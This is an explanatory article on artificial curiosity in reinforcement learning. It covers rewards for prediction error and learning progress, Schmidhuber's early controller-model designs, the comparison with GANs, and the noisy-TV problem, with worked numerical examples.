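# Artificial Curiosity: Rewarding Agents for Prediction Error and Learning Progress

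## What a curious agent is made of

Artificial curiosity is a family of machine learning methods that make an agent explore by giving it rewards based on its own model of the world. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a video game or a language model. Besides any reward for its task, it computes a reward for itself, for instance when its predictions fail (an idea from 1990) or improve (1991). Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, explains the motivation using the example of babies and scientists, who explore even when nobody rewards them for it. They lose interest in things they can already predict and in things that stay unpredictable after some effort.

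A curious agent has a part that acts, a part that predicts, and a rule that turns the predictor's state into reward for the acting part. The acting part learns by a general method that is not specific to curiosity.

### Learning from reward

That method is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the simplest algorithms to the common-sense rule from animal psychology that the tendency to repeat an action grows if something good follows it.

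The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the total reward it can expect over the future. Most versions discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 35 per cent as much if it comes ten steps later. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state.

One widely used algorithm, Q-learning, stores what the agent has learned in a table. Each row is a state, each column an action, and the entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then corrects one entry:

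Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a))

Here max Q(s′, ·) is the best entry in the row for the new state, and α is the step size, which sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose the table starts with all zeros, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. When the agent happens to reach a goal worth 1, the entry for its last move rises from 0 to 0.5. Each time it repeats the route, value spreads one move further back from the goal. On the second trip, the entry for the move before last rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225.

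### The controller and the world model

The controller is the part of the agent that chooses actions, and reinforcement learning trains it to collect reward. The world model learns to predict the next observation from past observations and actions. Training it requires no reward, because the learning algorithm compares each prediction with the observation that follows and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

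World models vary widely in power. Schmidhuber's early predictor was a recurrent neural network, a network with a memory, which predicted the next sensory input and reward from the whole history of inputs and actions. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* uses a much simpler, single-step model, which gives a next state and a reward for each state and action.

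Even the simple kind is useful for planning. Sutton placed an agent in a maze of 6 by 9 squares, where it had four possible moves. It received a reward of +1 at the goal and zero everywhere else. After each real move, the agent could rehearse imaginary moves inside its model. With 100 rehearsals per real move, it generally followed the best path by its fourth trip. With no rehearsals, it had learned only the final step of the route by the middle of its second trip, for the reason the arithmetic above suggests.

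Agents ordinarily use a world model for planning. Artificial curiosity also uses it to identify where the agent still has something to learn. Schmidhuber separates the goal from the means. The designer writes a formula that computes reward from the state of the predictor, and the controller's learning algorithm has to work out which sequences of actions earn that reward. The designer therefore doesn't have to tell the agent where the interesting parts of the world are.

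### When reward is rare

The need for such a reward is clearest in tasks where the environment almost never rewards the agent. Suppose an agent must make ten correct choices in a row to reach a goal, and each choice has four options, only one of them correct. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about once in a million tries. Each additional choice multiplies the average number of tries by four, so fifteen choices take about a billion.

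Practice does not help the agent until it finds a reward. While every reward and every entry in the table is zero, the Q-learning update computes 0 + α(0 + γ × 0 − 0), which is zero. Failed attempts therefore leave the table unchanged, and the agent is no better at the task on its millionth attempt than on its first. Researchers call this the sparse reward problem.

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that a single wrong choice spoils the attempt. In Sutton's maze, the agent can walk back after a wrong choice, so a wandering agent reaches the goal much sooner than the formula suggests. Tasks whose steps depend on one another are harder. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Barto and Chentanez simulated a playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two coloured blocks and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, music is playing and the bell rings.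 To make it cry out, the agent must turn on the light (it cannot tell the blocks apart in the dark), press the blue block to start the music, turn the light off again and kick the ball into the bell. This sequence takes 14 single actions.

Singh and colleagues gave two agents a reward for the monkey's cry, and gave one of them an extra reward for changes in light and sound that its model had predicted poorly. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the agent with the extra reward had a clear advantage. It learned to work the light early, then the music and the bell, and had most of the necessary skills by the time the monkey came within reach.

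The earlier calculation shows why this works if the agent also gets a reward halfway through its ten choices. Random search then needs about 4⁵ = 1,024 tries to find that point and, once the agent can repeat the first half reliably, about another 1,024 to find the rest. The total is about 2,000 tries instead of a million. This reduction depends on the extra reward falling somewhere useful, which the playroom's designers ensured by building in the rule that changes in light and sound were the events that counted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that intermediate rewards help, but weaker evidence that an agent can find the right ones without such a hint.

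### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Extrinsic reward comes from the environment or the designer for doing the task, such as +1 for reaching the end of a maze. Intrinsic reward is what the agent computes from its own learning or predictions. Authors also call it a curiosity reward or an exploration bonus.

In the theory of reinforcement learning, the agent is only the component that learns from reward. Everything else counts as its environment, including the machinery that produces the reward signal, which in an animal is inside the brain. Barto argues that the idea of an agent rewarding itself can seem odd because people take the word "agent" too literally. The learning algorithm receives the reward as a number and works the same way wherever that number came from.

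The usual way to combine the two is a weighted sum:

r_total = r_ext + β × r_int

Schmidhuber allows any function to combine the two rewards and gives their sum (β = 1) as his example. Singh and colleagues multiply their intrinsic reward by a constant, which has the same role as β.

The weight β sets how much intrinsic reward counts relative to task reward. For example, an agent at a fork might have time for only one branch. The left branch is a familiar path to an extrinsic reward of 1. The right branch leads to an unfamiliar room that would yield an intrinsic reward of 0.3 per step for ten steps, or 3 in total, before the agent had learned what was there. Ignoring discounting, the room is worth 3 when β = 1, so the agent explores it. When β = 0.1, the room is worth 0.3, so the agent takes the familiar path. When β = 0, intrinsic reward has no effect on the agent's choice.

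Before the agent has found any extrinsic reward, the exact size of β hardly matters in principle. Every option is worth β times its intrinsic reward, so any positive β ranks the options in the same order. The weight starts to matter once the agent has found the goal. The agent keeps wandering off from a task it could already do if the weight is too high, and settles for the first modest reward it finds if the weight is too low. The controller also has to learn from a changing reward, because the room at the fork gives less intrinsic reward on each visit as the model improves.

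Schmidhuber and Barto also disagree about what intrinsic reward is for. Schmidhuber takes it as given that building a world model is good and designs the reward to improve the model. Barto thinks the purpose is competence, meaning a broad set of reusable skills for controlling the environment. In his view, an agent needs only small, local models that serve particular skills. The two aims often coincide, since an agent that can work a light switch can usually predict the light as well. They differ for things an agent can learn to predict but never influence, such as the movement of the stars.

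### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A reward based on prediction has to be designed around the different reasons predictions fail. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data can remove it. An agent that has never pressed a certain switch does not know whether it controls the lamp or the fan, but can find out by pressing it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world itself, so it remains however much data the agent collects. An agent that has watched a million flips of a fair coin still has an even chance of being wrong about the next one.

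Both kinds of uncertainty can be present in the same object. Suppose a coin may be biased, and the agent sees 50 heads in 100 flips. It estimates the chance of heads at 0.5, with a standard error of 0.05. After 5,000 heads in 10,000 flips, the standard error is 0.005. The epistemic uncertainty has shrunk by a factor of ten, but the next flip is just as hard to predict.

One cannot tell from the size of a single prediction error which kind of uncertainty produced it. Schmidhuber adds another cause of error, the predictor's computational limits. A model may be unable to represent a perfectly regular pattern, so the pattern is indistinguishable from noise for that model, although a larger one could learn it.

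### Precursors

Psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists had worked on parts of this design before or around 1990. Their work lacked a reward computed from a learning model's errors or improvement and fed to a general reinforcement learner.

The psychology came mainly from Daniel Berlyne. In the 1930s and 1940s the dominant theories traced behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, and they had trouble explaining why hungry rats explored before they ate. Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y Exploracion*, the Spanish translation of a 1966 article, defined curiosity as the discomfort of missing information, which drives an animal to look for that particular information. He distinguished this from "diversive" exploration, the search for stimulation of any sort. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, describe his further distinction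 between perceptual curiosity, which novel stimuli arouse and continued exposure dulls, and epistemic curiosity, the mainly human drive to acquire knowledge. In one experiment, Berlyne showed people pairs of animal drawings in which one drawing stayed the same from trial to trial and the other changed, and they spent less and less time looking at the one that stayed the same. In others, looking time rose with the complexity of a figure, then fell when the complexity became extreme. He suggested that information theory could help to measure novelty and surprise, but he offered no algorithm. Artificial curiosity needs surprise for two purposes that Barto distinguishes: to correct predictions, as in many learning rules, and to motivate behaviour, as in Berlyne's account.

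Statisticians treated the problem as one of choosing experiments. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, considered experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, his criterion selects the experiment that maximises the expected information in the experimenter's beliefs after the data are in. Suppose one of eight machine parts is faulty and each is equally likely to be the faulty one, which amounts to 3 bits of uncertainty. A test that shows which half of the machine contains the fault always removes 1 bit. A test of a single part removes only 0.54 bits on average, because it will probably just clear that part. Fedorov's *Theory of Optimal Experiments* followed in 1972, and *Optimal experimental design* (2024) still refers readers to it for the field's history. The field also covers sequential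 designs, in which earlier results guide the choice of the next experiment. But an agent needs more than a criterion for ranking experiments. A robot may need a long series of actions before it can perform the informative experiment, and it has to learn that series from experience.

Lenat (1976), in *AM*, described a program that explored elementary mathematics with no particular problem to solve. AM started with 115 concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics proposed tasks, such as examining the inverse of an interesting function, and others estimated how interesting a concept was. The program kept a list of possible tasks and always carried out the one with the best supporting reasons. It arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and the primes, and it conjectured (but could not prove) that every number has a unique factorisation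 into primes. However, its criteria for what was interesting came from Lenat's rules and did not grow with its knowledge. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed AM's ultimate limitation to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had reached.

Sutton's exploration bonus comes closest, though it is more a contemporary than a forerunner, since Barto dates it to 1991. Sutton's program, one of a class he named Dyna, counted the time steps n since the agent had last tried each action in each state. It added ε√n to the reward in the Q-learning update, where ε is a small constant. An action untried for 100 steps gets a bonus of 10ε, and after 10,000 steps the bonus is 100ε. Sutton tested this by letting three agents learn a long route through a maze, then opening a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only the agent with the bonus found it. Before the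 shortcut opened, that agent had collected reward at a slightly lower rate because it kept rechecking what it knew, and Sutton expected it to fall behind permanently in a maze that never changed. He suggested that a further learning process might tune ε to how changeable the world is. The bonus does reach a general reinforcement learner, but it depends only on how long ago the agent last tried the action in that state. After 100 steps untried, an action whose result the model has predicted correctly a thousand times gets the same bonus as one whose result the model has always got wrong.

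## Rewarding the world model's errors

Unlike Sutton's bonus, Schmidhuber's first curiosity reward depends on how well the model predicts. The agent receives reward whenever an observation differs from the world model's prediction, so the controller learns to cause events that the model predicts wrongly. Schmidhuber set out the idea in a technical report and his doctoral thesis, both from 1990, and then in a conference paper, *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991).

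### Two networks that learn together

The proposal extends a pair of recurrent neural networks that Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, presented at a summer school. One network is the controller and the other is the world model. The controller's inputs include ordinary sensor readings and a few special units for pain and reward. (A unit is an artificial neuron, and its activation is a number.) The designer fixes a desired activation for each special unit, such as zero for pain, and the controller has to minimise

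Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ(t))²

Here yᵢ(t) is the activation of special unit i at time t and cᵢ is its desired activation. The sum runs over all special units and all future time steps.

In the version where both networks learn at once, each time step has four parts:

1. The controller computes an action from its inputs and its memory of earlier ones.
2. The agent carries out the action, and new sensor readings arrive, including any pain.
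3. The model predicts those readings without seeing them.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its error, then adjusts the controller to bring the special units closer to their desired activations.

Adjusting the controller requires information about how a small change in the action would have changed the pain. The environment does not provide this information, but the model can, because it is a network whose output changes smoothly with its input. The algorithm works backwards through the model to find which changes to the controller would reduce the predicted pain. Q-learning needs no such model because it uses only the reward the agent received.

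Schmidhuber saw a danger in training both networks at once. The controller might settle on a few actions, and the model would then never learn what the alternatives do. A poor model would in turn keep the controller stuck on those few actions. His first remedy was to add randomness to the controller's actions. In a related system, a controller had learned to move an artificial retina across an image until it found a target. The controller and the model could learn this task together only with added randomness, and the model still ended up accurate only in the situations that the controller usually met.

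### A unit that predicts the model's error

Random actions sometimes reach places the model doesn't know, but only by accident, whereas a curious agent searches for them deliberately. The first implementation, described in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), gave the model network one extra output unit. After each prediction, the learning algorithm measured the model's error and trained the extra unit to output a function of that error, in the simplest case a linear one. The unit therefore learned to estimate how wrong the model would be. The algorithm trained the controller to produce action sequences that activated this unit.

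The algorithm needs the extra unit because the agent can measure an error only after it has acted. Training the controller requires an estimate of how the error depends on the action, which the unit provides. Suppose the controller's output u, between 0 and 1, sets how hard a robot pushes a switch, and the unit estimates the error as 0.1 + 0.7u. Pushing harder raises the expected error, so training increases u. Once the model has learned what the switch does, the estimate is about 0.1 for any u, and curiosity no longer leads training to increase u.

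The error estimate was one of several rewards in this design. The model also predicted the others, such as pain, and the controller's training used them all.

### Boredom

An agent of this kind loses interest in what it has learned, although nobody has programmed it to. Suppose a switch makes a lamp flash, and the agent has never pressed it. The model expects no flash, so the first press produces a squared error of 1. If each press halves the squared error, and the reward equals the squared error, the agent collects

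1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

The first five presses yield 1.94 of this total, and all later presses yield the remaining 0.06. The reward falls because the model improves, and the controller turns to parts of the environment that the model still predicts badly, an effect Schmidhuber called boredom.

Suppose the agent can also ring a bell. The first ring would produce a squared error of 0.3, and this error also halves with each ring. An agent that always chooses the larger reward presses the switch twice, for rewards of 1 and 0.5. A third press would bring only 0.25, so it rings the bell for 0.3. The bell's next reward is then 0.15, so the agent goes back to the lamp. It continues to alternate until neither object yields much reward.

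A controller that has to learn these values will lag behind them. If it uses the Q-learning update with α = 0.5, ignores future rewards and starts from zero, its estimated value of pressing the switch is 0.5 after the first press, 0.5 after the second and 0.375 after the third. The fourth press then gives a reward of only 0.125, a third of the estimate. The agent therefore stays with the lamp somewhat longer than the model's errors would justify.

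### The assumption behind the reward

The lamp yields a total reward of 2 only because the model learns it quickly. If each press multiplies the squared error by a factor q, the total reward is 1/(1 − q). This is 2 for q = 0.5, 10 for q = 0.9 and 100 for q = 0.99, even if the model learns an equally simple fact in each case. With q = 1 the model never improves and the reward never stops, as with truly random events.

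Rewarding error therefore makes sense only if a high error means that the model is about to improve. Schmidhuber acknowledged in 2005 that his 1990 proposal had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" this. The assumption already appears in the summer-school paper, where he proposed to reward actions that "increase the model network's knowledge about the world". But the first implementation measured the model's error, which shows how much knowledge is missing but not how much the agent can gain.

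Schmidhuber had already objected before 2005, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, that the controller would concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts of its environment. He added that some learnable things are difficult, and that one might want an agent to master the easy ones first. An agent rewarded for error tends to do the reverse. Suppose two objects both start with a squared error of 1, one with q = 0.5 and the other with q = 0.9. After trying the easy object once, the agent tries the hard one seven times before the easy one again offers the larger reward.

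### Thrun and Moller's competence network

Sebastian Thrun and Knut Moller developed a closely related method at about the same time. Schmidhuber cited their March 1991 technical report and noted that they used the term "competence network" for a network that estimates a model's reliability. In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, Thrun and Moller steered the agent towards regions where the model was inaccurate because they assumed that it would learn most there. They stated this assumption openly, whereas Schmidhuber had left it implicit.

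After each action, Thrun and Moller's algorithm trains the competence network to output the world model's latest error, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then picks five random combinations of state and action and moves the network's output for each slightly towards 1, the largest possible error. Estimates for neglected regions therefore rise until the agent revisits them. This second rule resembles Sutton's bonus for actions the agent has not tried recently. Thrun and Moller justified it on the grounds that a model may lose what it has learned and an environment may change.

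The agent uses the competence network to choose its next action. It minimises

E = (1 − Γ) × E_explore + Γ × E_exploit

where E_explore is small when the predicted model error is large, and E_exploit is small when the action brings the agent close to its goal. The weight Γ lies between 0 and 1. A fixed compromise could leave a robot standing still between an unexplored corner and its goal, so Thrun and Moller made Γ switch between values near 0 and values near 1. Unlike Schmidhuber's controller, their agent does not learn to collect curiosity reward over a long sequence of actions.

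They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a room without hitting the walls or an obstacle. Two equally good paths led around the obstacle. The figures below are averages over 20 repetitions, and the last column gives the model's error as a percentage of its initial value.

| Method | Runs | Crashes | Paths found | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | 10,000 | 9,993 | 0 | 2.5% |
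| Exploitation only | 15,000 | 11,000 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Competence network with switching | 15,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 0.4% |

The competence network found both paths and produced the best model. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeking errors. The switching rule turned exploration off when the model predicted a collision, which must account for some of the reduction in crashes. Random exploration also had a third fewer runs. The room was an easy case for the assumption, since the model could learn nearly all of it. Thrun and Moller warned that their method tries to explore more or less everything, which is impossible in a large environment. They suggested adding a measure of relevance to rule out regions that don't matter for the task.

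### What Schmidhuber had tested

Schmidhuber's evidence from the same period is thinner. The tests in his summer-school paper used the two networks without curiosity. A controller had learned to act as a flip-flop, a device that stores one bit, without a teacher providing the correct outputs. Pole-balancing experiments were still under way. The paper describes curiosity in a few sentences and refers to the 1991 conference paper.

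In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber described the error-seeking controller as an implementation but gave no results for it. The experiments he reported rewarded improvement instead of error. Schmidhuber (2010) listed the error reward among the variants he had implemented, which shows that a program existed but not how well it explored compared with random actions.

### The controller as the model's opponent

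The model network learns to minimise its total prediction error, while the controller network learns to maximise that same error. Game theorists call this a minimax game, and Schmidhuber (2019) presents the 1990 proposal as one.

This reading came later; *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* discusses curiosity, boredom and mismatches between expectation and reality, but does not mention a game. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) also reinterprets the proposal, treating it as an early approximation of a reward for compression progress, the number of bits saved when an improved model re-encodes the agent's history. The minimax description captures the central idea well but simplifies the first implementation. That model also had to minimise the error of its extra unit, and the controller's objective also included pain and other rewards besides E.

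The minimax description matters because of a dispute over generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Goodfellow explained the method in an interview with Bauman (2025), *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*. One network, the generator, produces images, such as faces. A second, the discriminator, receives both real photographs and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training pushes the discriminator's estimates towards 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that receive higher estimates.

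Schmidhuber claims that GANs are an application of artificial curiosity to a very simple environment, where an output has the effect 1 if it belongs to a given set, such as a set of real photographs, and 0 otherwise. The generator acts as the controller, and the discriminator acts as the world model, which predicts the effect. For a fake image, whose effect is 0, the discriminator's squared error is 0.01 if its estimate is 0.1 and 0.81 if its estimate is 0.9. A controller rewarded for the model's error would therefore learn to make convincing fakes, just as the generator does. Both methods also train the acting network by passing the learning signal back through the predicting network.

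In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues compared GANs with another of Schmidhuber's methods, predictability minimization, in which one network encodes data and learns to make the parts of its code hard for a second network to predict. Schmidhuber insists that this method is a minimax game, though that is disputed. The comparison doesn't explain how GANs differ from curiosity, but what Goodfellow said in the interview about their purpose suggests an answer. A GAN has to match a fixed collection of examples, and its designers don't want it to invent anything outside that distribution. A curious controller has no such target, and its reward shrinks as the model learns to predict what the controller discovers.

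The training data also differ. A discriminator learns partly from real photographs that the generator did not make, whereas a curious agent's model learns from the results of the agent's own actions. A GAN also labels every generated image as fake, even one that exactly matches a real photograph, because it doesn't check whether the image belongs to a set. Such a match is so unlikely with large photographs that this hardly matters, but it would matter for a small set of simple patterns.

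A GAN and an exploring agent differ most in how training should end. In the ideal outcome that Goodfellow describes, the generated faces are so realistic that the discriminator cannot tell them from real ones. It then outputs 0.5 for every image, so each fake still produces a squared error of 0.25. If an exploring agent's world model could likewise do no better than guess, the agent would keep receiving reward even though the model had stopped learning.

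Goodfellow traces his idea to an argument with fellow students in 2014. They wanted to judge generated images by checking statistics for every triplet of pixels, and he proposed that a second network should learn which features to check. His account is relevant to whether earlier work influenced him, but Schmidhuber's narrower claim is about the mathematics, and there he has a good case. More than twenty years before GANs, he proposed pitting a network that acts against a network that predicts. Calling GANs a special case of curiosity is less convincing, because it treats checking whether an output belongs to a set as an environment to explore and ignores what each method is for.

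## Why randomness captures an agent that seeks errors

In 1991, Schmidhuber objected that his own reward draws the controller to whatever is inherently unpredictable. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for prediction error tends to stay with a source of randomness because it can never learn to predict it, so the boredom that makes the agent leave the lamp never sets in.

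### A coin beside the lamp

Suppose the agent can either press the lamp's switch or flip a fair coin. Before each flip, the model outputs a number x between 0 and 1, and the result counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the true chance of heads is p, the expected squared error is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (x − p)² measures how wrong the model is about the coin, and learning reduces it to zero. The term p(1 − p) does not contain x, so learning cannot change it. For a fair coin, the best prediction is 0.5, which is 0.5 away from either result, so the squared error is 0.25 on every flip.

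The lamp always flashes when the agent presses the switch, so p = 1 and the second term is zero. The total reward from the lamp therefore never exceeds 2, however often the agent presses, while a hundred coin flips yield 25 and a thousand yield 250. An agent that always chooses the larger reward first presses the switch twice, for rewards of 1 and 0.5. The lamp and the coin then both offer 0.25, and after one more press the agent flips the coin forever.

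A controller that plans further ahead still chooses the coin. With a discount factor of 0.9, flipping forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5, while pressing forever is worth about 1.8. The controller is correctly maximizing the reward the designer chose, since the coin is the best long-run source of it.

Giving curiosity a smaller weight β does not solve the problem either. Suppose the agent must leave the coin to reach a goal worth 1 that is ten steps away, so the goal's discounted value is 0.35. The coin is worth 2.5β, so the agent stays with it if β is above 0.14. A smaller β would send the agent to the goal only if it already knew where the goal was. Until then, it can compare only intrinsic rewards, and β scales the coin's and the lamp's rewards by the same factor, so lowering β does not change which one the agent prefers.

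### Splitting surprisal in two

The same split holds for surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Let h be the agent's history, including its latest action, and s the next observation. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about how the environment works, such as whether a coin is fair. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible θ and predicts s by averaging over them. For any θ,

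−log p(s | h) = log [p(s | h, θ) / p(s | h)] − log p(s | h, θ)

because the two terms containing θ cancel. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals p(θ | h, s) / p(θ | h), which is the factor by which the observation changed the agent's belief in θ. Averaging both sides over θ and s, weighted by the agent's beliefs, gives

expected surprisal = information gain + H(s | h, θ)

Information gain is the expected divergence of the agent's beliefs after an observation from its beliefs before it. H(s | h, θ) is the entropy of the outcome given the true dynamics, which is the surprisal that would remain for an observer who knew how the environment works.

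For example, an agent may know that a coin is either fair or double-headed, with equal probability. It expects heads with probability 0.75, so its expected surprisal on the first flip is 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.31 bits are information gain and 0.5 bits are the coin's average entropy (1 bit if it is fair, 0 if it is double-headed). If the flip comes up tails, the agent knows that the coin is fair. It has nothing more to learn, but still receives 1 bit of surprisal for every later flip. If the first ten flips all come up heads, the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that the coin is double-headed, and its expected surprisal falls below 0.01 bits.

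The total expected information gain over all flips cannot exceed 1 bit, because the agent began with only 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it had, but the entropy term has no such limit. In a deterministic environment that the agent observes fully, the entropy is zero, so surprisal is a good measure of what the agent has yet to learn.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove this identity for a predictor that performs exact Bayesian inference. Neural networks only approximate such inference, so for them the split is only approximate.

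The entropy term also determines which source of randomness the agent prefers. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that the expected reward under a perfect model is the entropy of the transition, so the agent seeks the transitions with the highest entropy. A screen of 200 pixels, each black or white at random, has an entropy of 200 bits per image. The coin has only 1 bit per flip, so the agent would leave it for the screen.

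Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested this on a 30-by-30 grid in which each cell showed the agent a pattern of 200 binary pixels. Cells in the left half had fixed patterns that a model could learn, while cells in the right half showed a new random pattern at each visit. After 35,000 steps, the average distance between the model's predictions and the true patterns in the left half was 2.35 for an agent that moved at random and 7.11 for an agent rewarded for prediction error. A model that outputs 0.5 for every pixel would score 7.07, so the error-rewarded agent's model had learned practically nothing about the left half. The agent had stopped visiting that half within the first few thousand steps.

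The grid made capture easy, because the agent started on the noisy side and could explore the obstacle-free space by moving randomly. The result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters elsewhere. Burda and colleagues didn't see the effect in the video games they tried, and had to build an environment to demonstrate it.

### Noise in one place and noise on demand

Randomness does not change which option an agent prefers if it raises the expected reward of every option equally. Suppose a robot's camera adds the same amount of grain to every image, and this raises the expected reward everywhere by, for instance, 0.25. The first press of the lamp's switch now yields 1.25 and a familiar wall yields 0.25, so the robot still prefers the lamp. However, the grain makes individual rewards more erratic, so the controller needs more experience to tell the options apart.

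Noise captures an agent when some places are noisier than others. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels cannot work out where each leaf will be, so it keeps watching them even though their movement has no effect on it. It has to stay where it can see the leaves to keep collecting the reward. A designer could try to solve this by making the model ignore anything that neither affects the agent nor is affected by it.

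That solution fails if the agent can produce the noise itself. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) imagine an agent in a maze with a valuable goal somewhere and a remote control for a television. Each press of the remote shows an image picked at random from a fixed set. With eight equally likely images, every press yields 3 bits of surprisal. The images soon stop being new to the agent, but it still cannot predict which one comes next. Because it carries the remote, it can keep changing the picture without exploring the maze. And because its own action changes the picture, a model that represents only what the agent can influence will still include the television. Burda and colleagues had already put such a television in a simulated maze and found that it greatly slowed learning.

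In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) call the two cases state noise and action-triggered noise. They write an observation as g(s′, a) + ε, where g is the part the model can learn from the new state s′ and the action a, and ε is noise unrelated to the environment's dynamics. This formula fits a hissing screen well but the remote control less neatly, because each image is an ordinary picture and only the choice of picture is random.

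Savinov and colleagues found a similar problem without adding a television. They trained agents in computer-generated mazes with the simulator's standard actions, which include firing a weapon. An agent rewarded for prediction error learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. This is better evidence that the problem can arise by accident than a trap built on purpose, although the ammunition supply limited how long the reward could last.

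### Randomness in the agent's own behaviour

An agent's body can also produce noise. Pathak and colleagues mention noise in a robot's actuation, which makes its hand move slightly differently each time it carries out the same command. The robot cannot avoid this noise, but it can choose actions that magnify it. Suppose its hand lands about 1 millimetre from where the model expects. If the robot puts down a cup, the cup is also about 1 millimetre off, for a squared error of about 1. If it knocks a ball across the table and the ball ends up 10 millimetres off, the squared error is 100. A reward for error would therefore favour knocking balls over placing cups, even after the model had learned all it could about both.

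The controller's choices can be random too, since many learning algorithms make it try random actions. This does no harm if the model receives the chosen action before it predicts the result. But a model that predicts several steps ahead may not know the later actions. If the controller picks among four moves with equal probability, and each leads to a different place, every unknown move adds 2 bits to the expected surprisal. Behaving more regularly would remove this uncertainty but also reduce the agent's reward, so the controller has a reason to remain erratic.

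### Regularities beyond the model's capacity

A model can also keep failing to predict data that isn't random. Schmidhuber gives the decimal expansion of π as an example. A short program can compute every digit, but he notes that a simple statistical learner that sees only the last few digits does no better than guessing. Its surprisal stays at log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per digit, however many digits it reads.

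The Bayesian identity does not cover this case, because it assumes that the true dynamics are among the possibilities the agent considers. For an arbitrary model, the corresponding formula is

expected surprisal = entropy of the outcome + divergence of the model from the truth

where the average is now over what really happens. For π the entropy is zero and the whole 3.3 bits are divergence. This model cannot reduce them, so its agent treats the digits of π like the rolls of a ten-sided die.

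Missing information has the same effect as randomness. If a person in another room sometimes cuts the power to the lamp, an agent that cannot see the person will find the lamp unpredictable. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that lacks information or capacity, and a training process that fails to find the best available model. Only the error due to too little data is a useful guide to exploration, and in practice all four causes occur together.

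Savinov and colleagues' mazes seem to contain such a mixture. When they removed the firing action and all task reward, the agent rewarded for prediction error tended to stay near walls with varied textures. They suspected that its view changed most there, which made the next image harder to predict. The agent scored 87 on a measure of area covered, while an agent trained by the same algorithm with no reward of any kind scored 217. The walls hindered exploration much as a television would, although they did not flicker at random.

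Whether an agent should ignore regularities that its model cannot learn depends on whether the model will stay the same. Bhaskara and Wang argue that it should ignore them, because a model with limited capacity is better used on what it can learn. But if a designer later gives the agent a larger model, a longer memory or another sensor, the agent can learn some of the regularities it ignored, although it still cannot predict a fair coin.

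### Where the name comes from

Schmidhuber's 1991 paper doesn't mention a screen, but by 2008 he was describing an agent in front of a screen full of white noise, the flicker of an untuned television. Pathak and colleagues took the example from a 2010 paper by Schmidhuber and changed the screen to a television.

Burda and colleagues used the name "noisy TV" in two 2018 papers. In the August paper, they called the problem "a common thought experiment", which suggests that researchers already knew the idea. They described a television that changes channels at random when the agent takes an action. In the October paper, they used the name for a television showing white noise and said that a coin flip would attract the agent in the same way. So from early on, the name has covered both noise the agent triggers and noise that stays in one place, and a method that copes with one does not necessarily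 cope with the other. Later authors often credit the problem to Schmidhuber. For example, *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites his 1991 work.

### What a remedy has to do

Reversing the reward, so that the agent seeks what it can predict, would not help. Schmidhuber contrasts the white-noise screen with a dark room, where an agent soon predicts every observation perfectly. The agent learns nothing from either, so a good reward should be zero in both cases but positive for a lamp that the agent has not yet tried.

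If the designer knew how random everything was, subtracting the error due to randomness from the reward would be enough. The coin's reward would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and the lamp's would not change. For comparison, Bhaskara and Wang included an agent of this kind, which was given the true noise level of every cell. Late in training, it spent 95 per cent of its time in the learnable half of the grid, and its model's final error there was 1.74.

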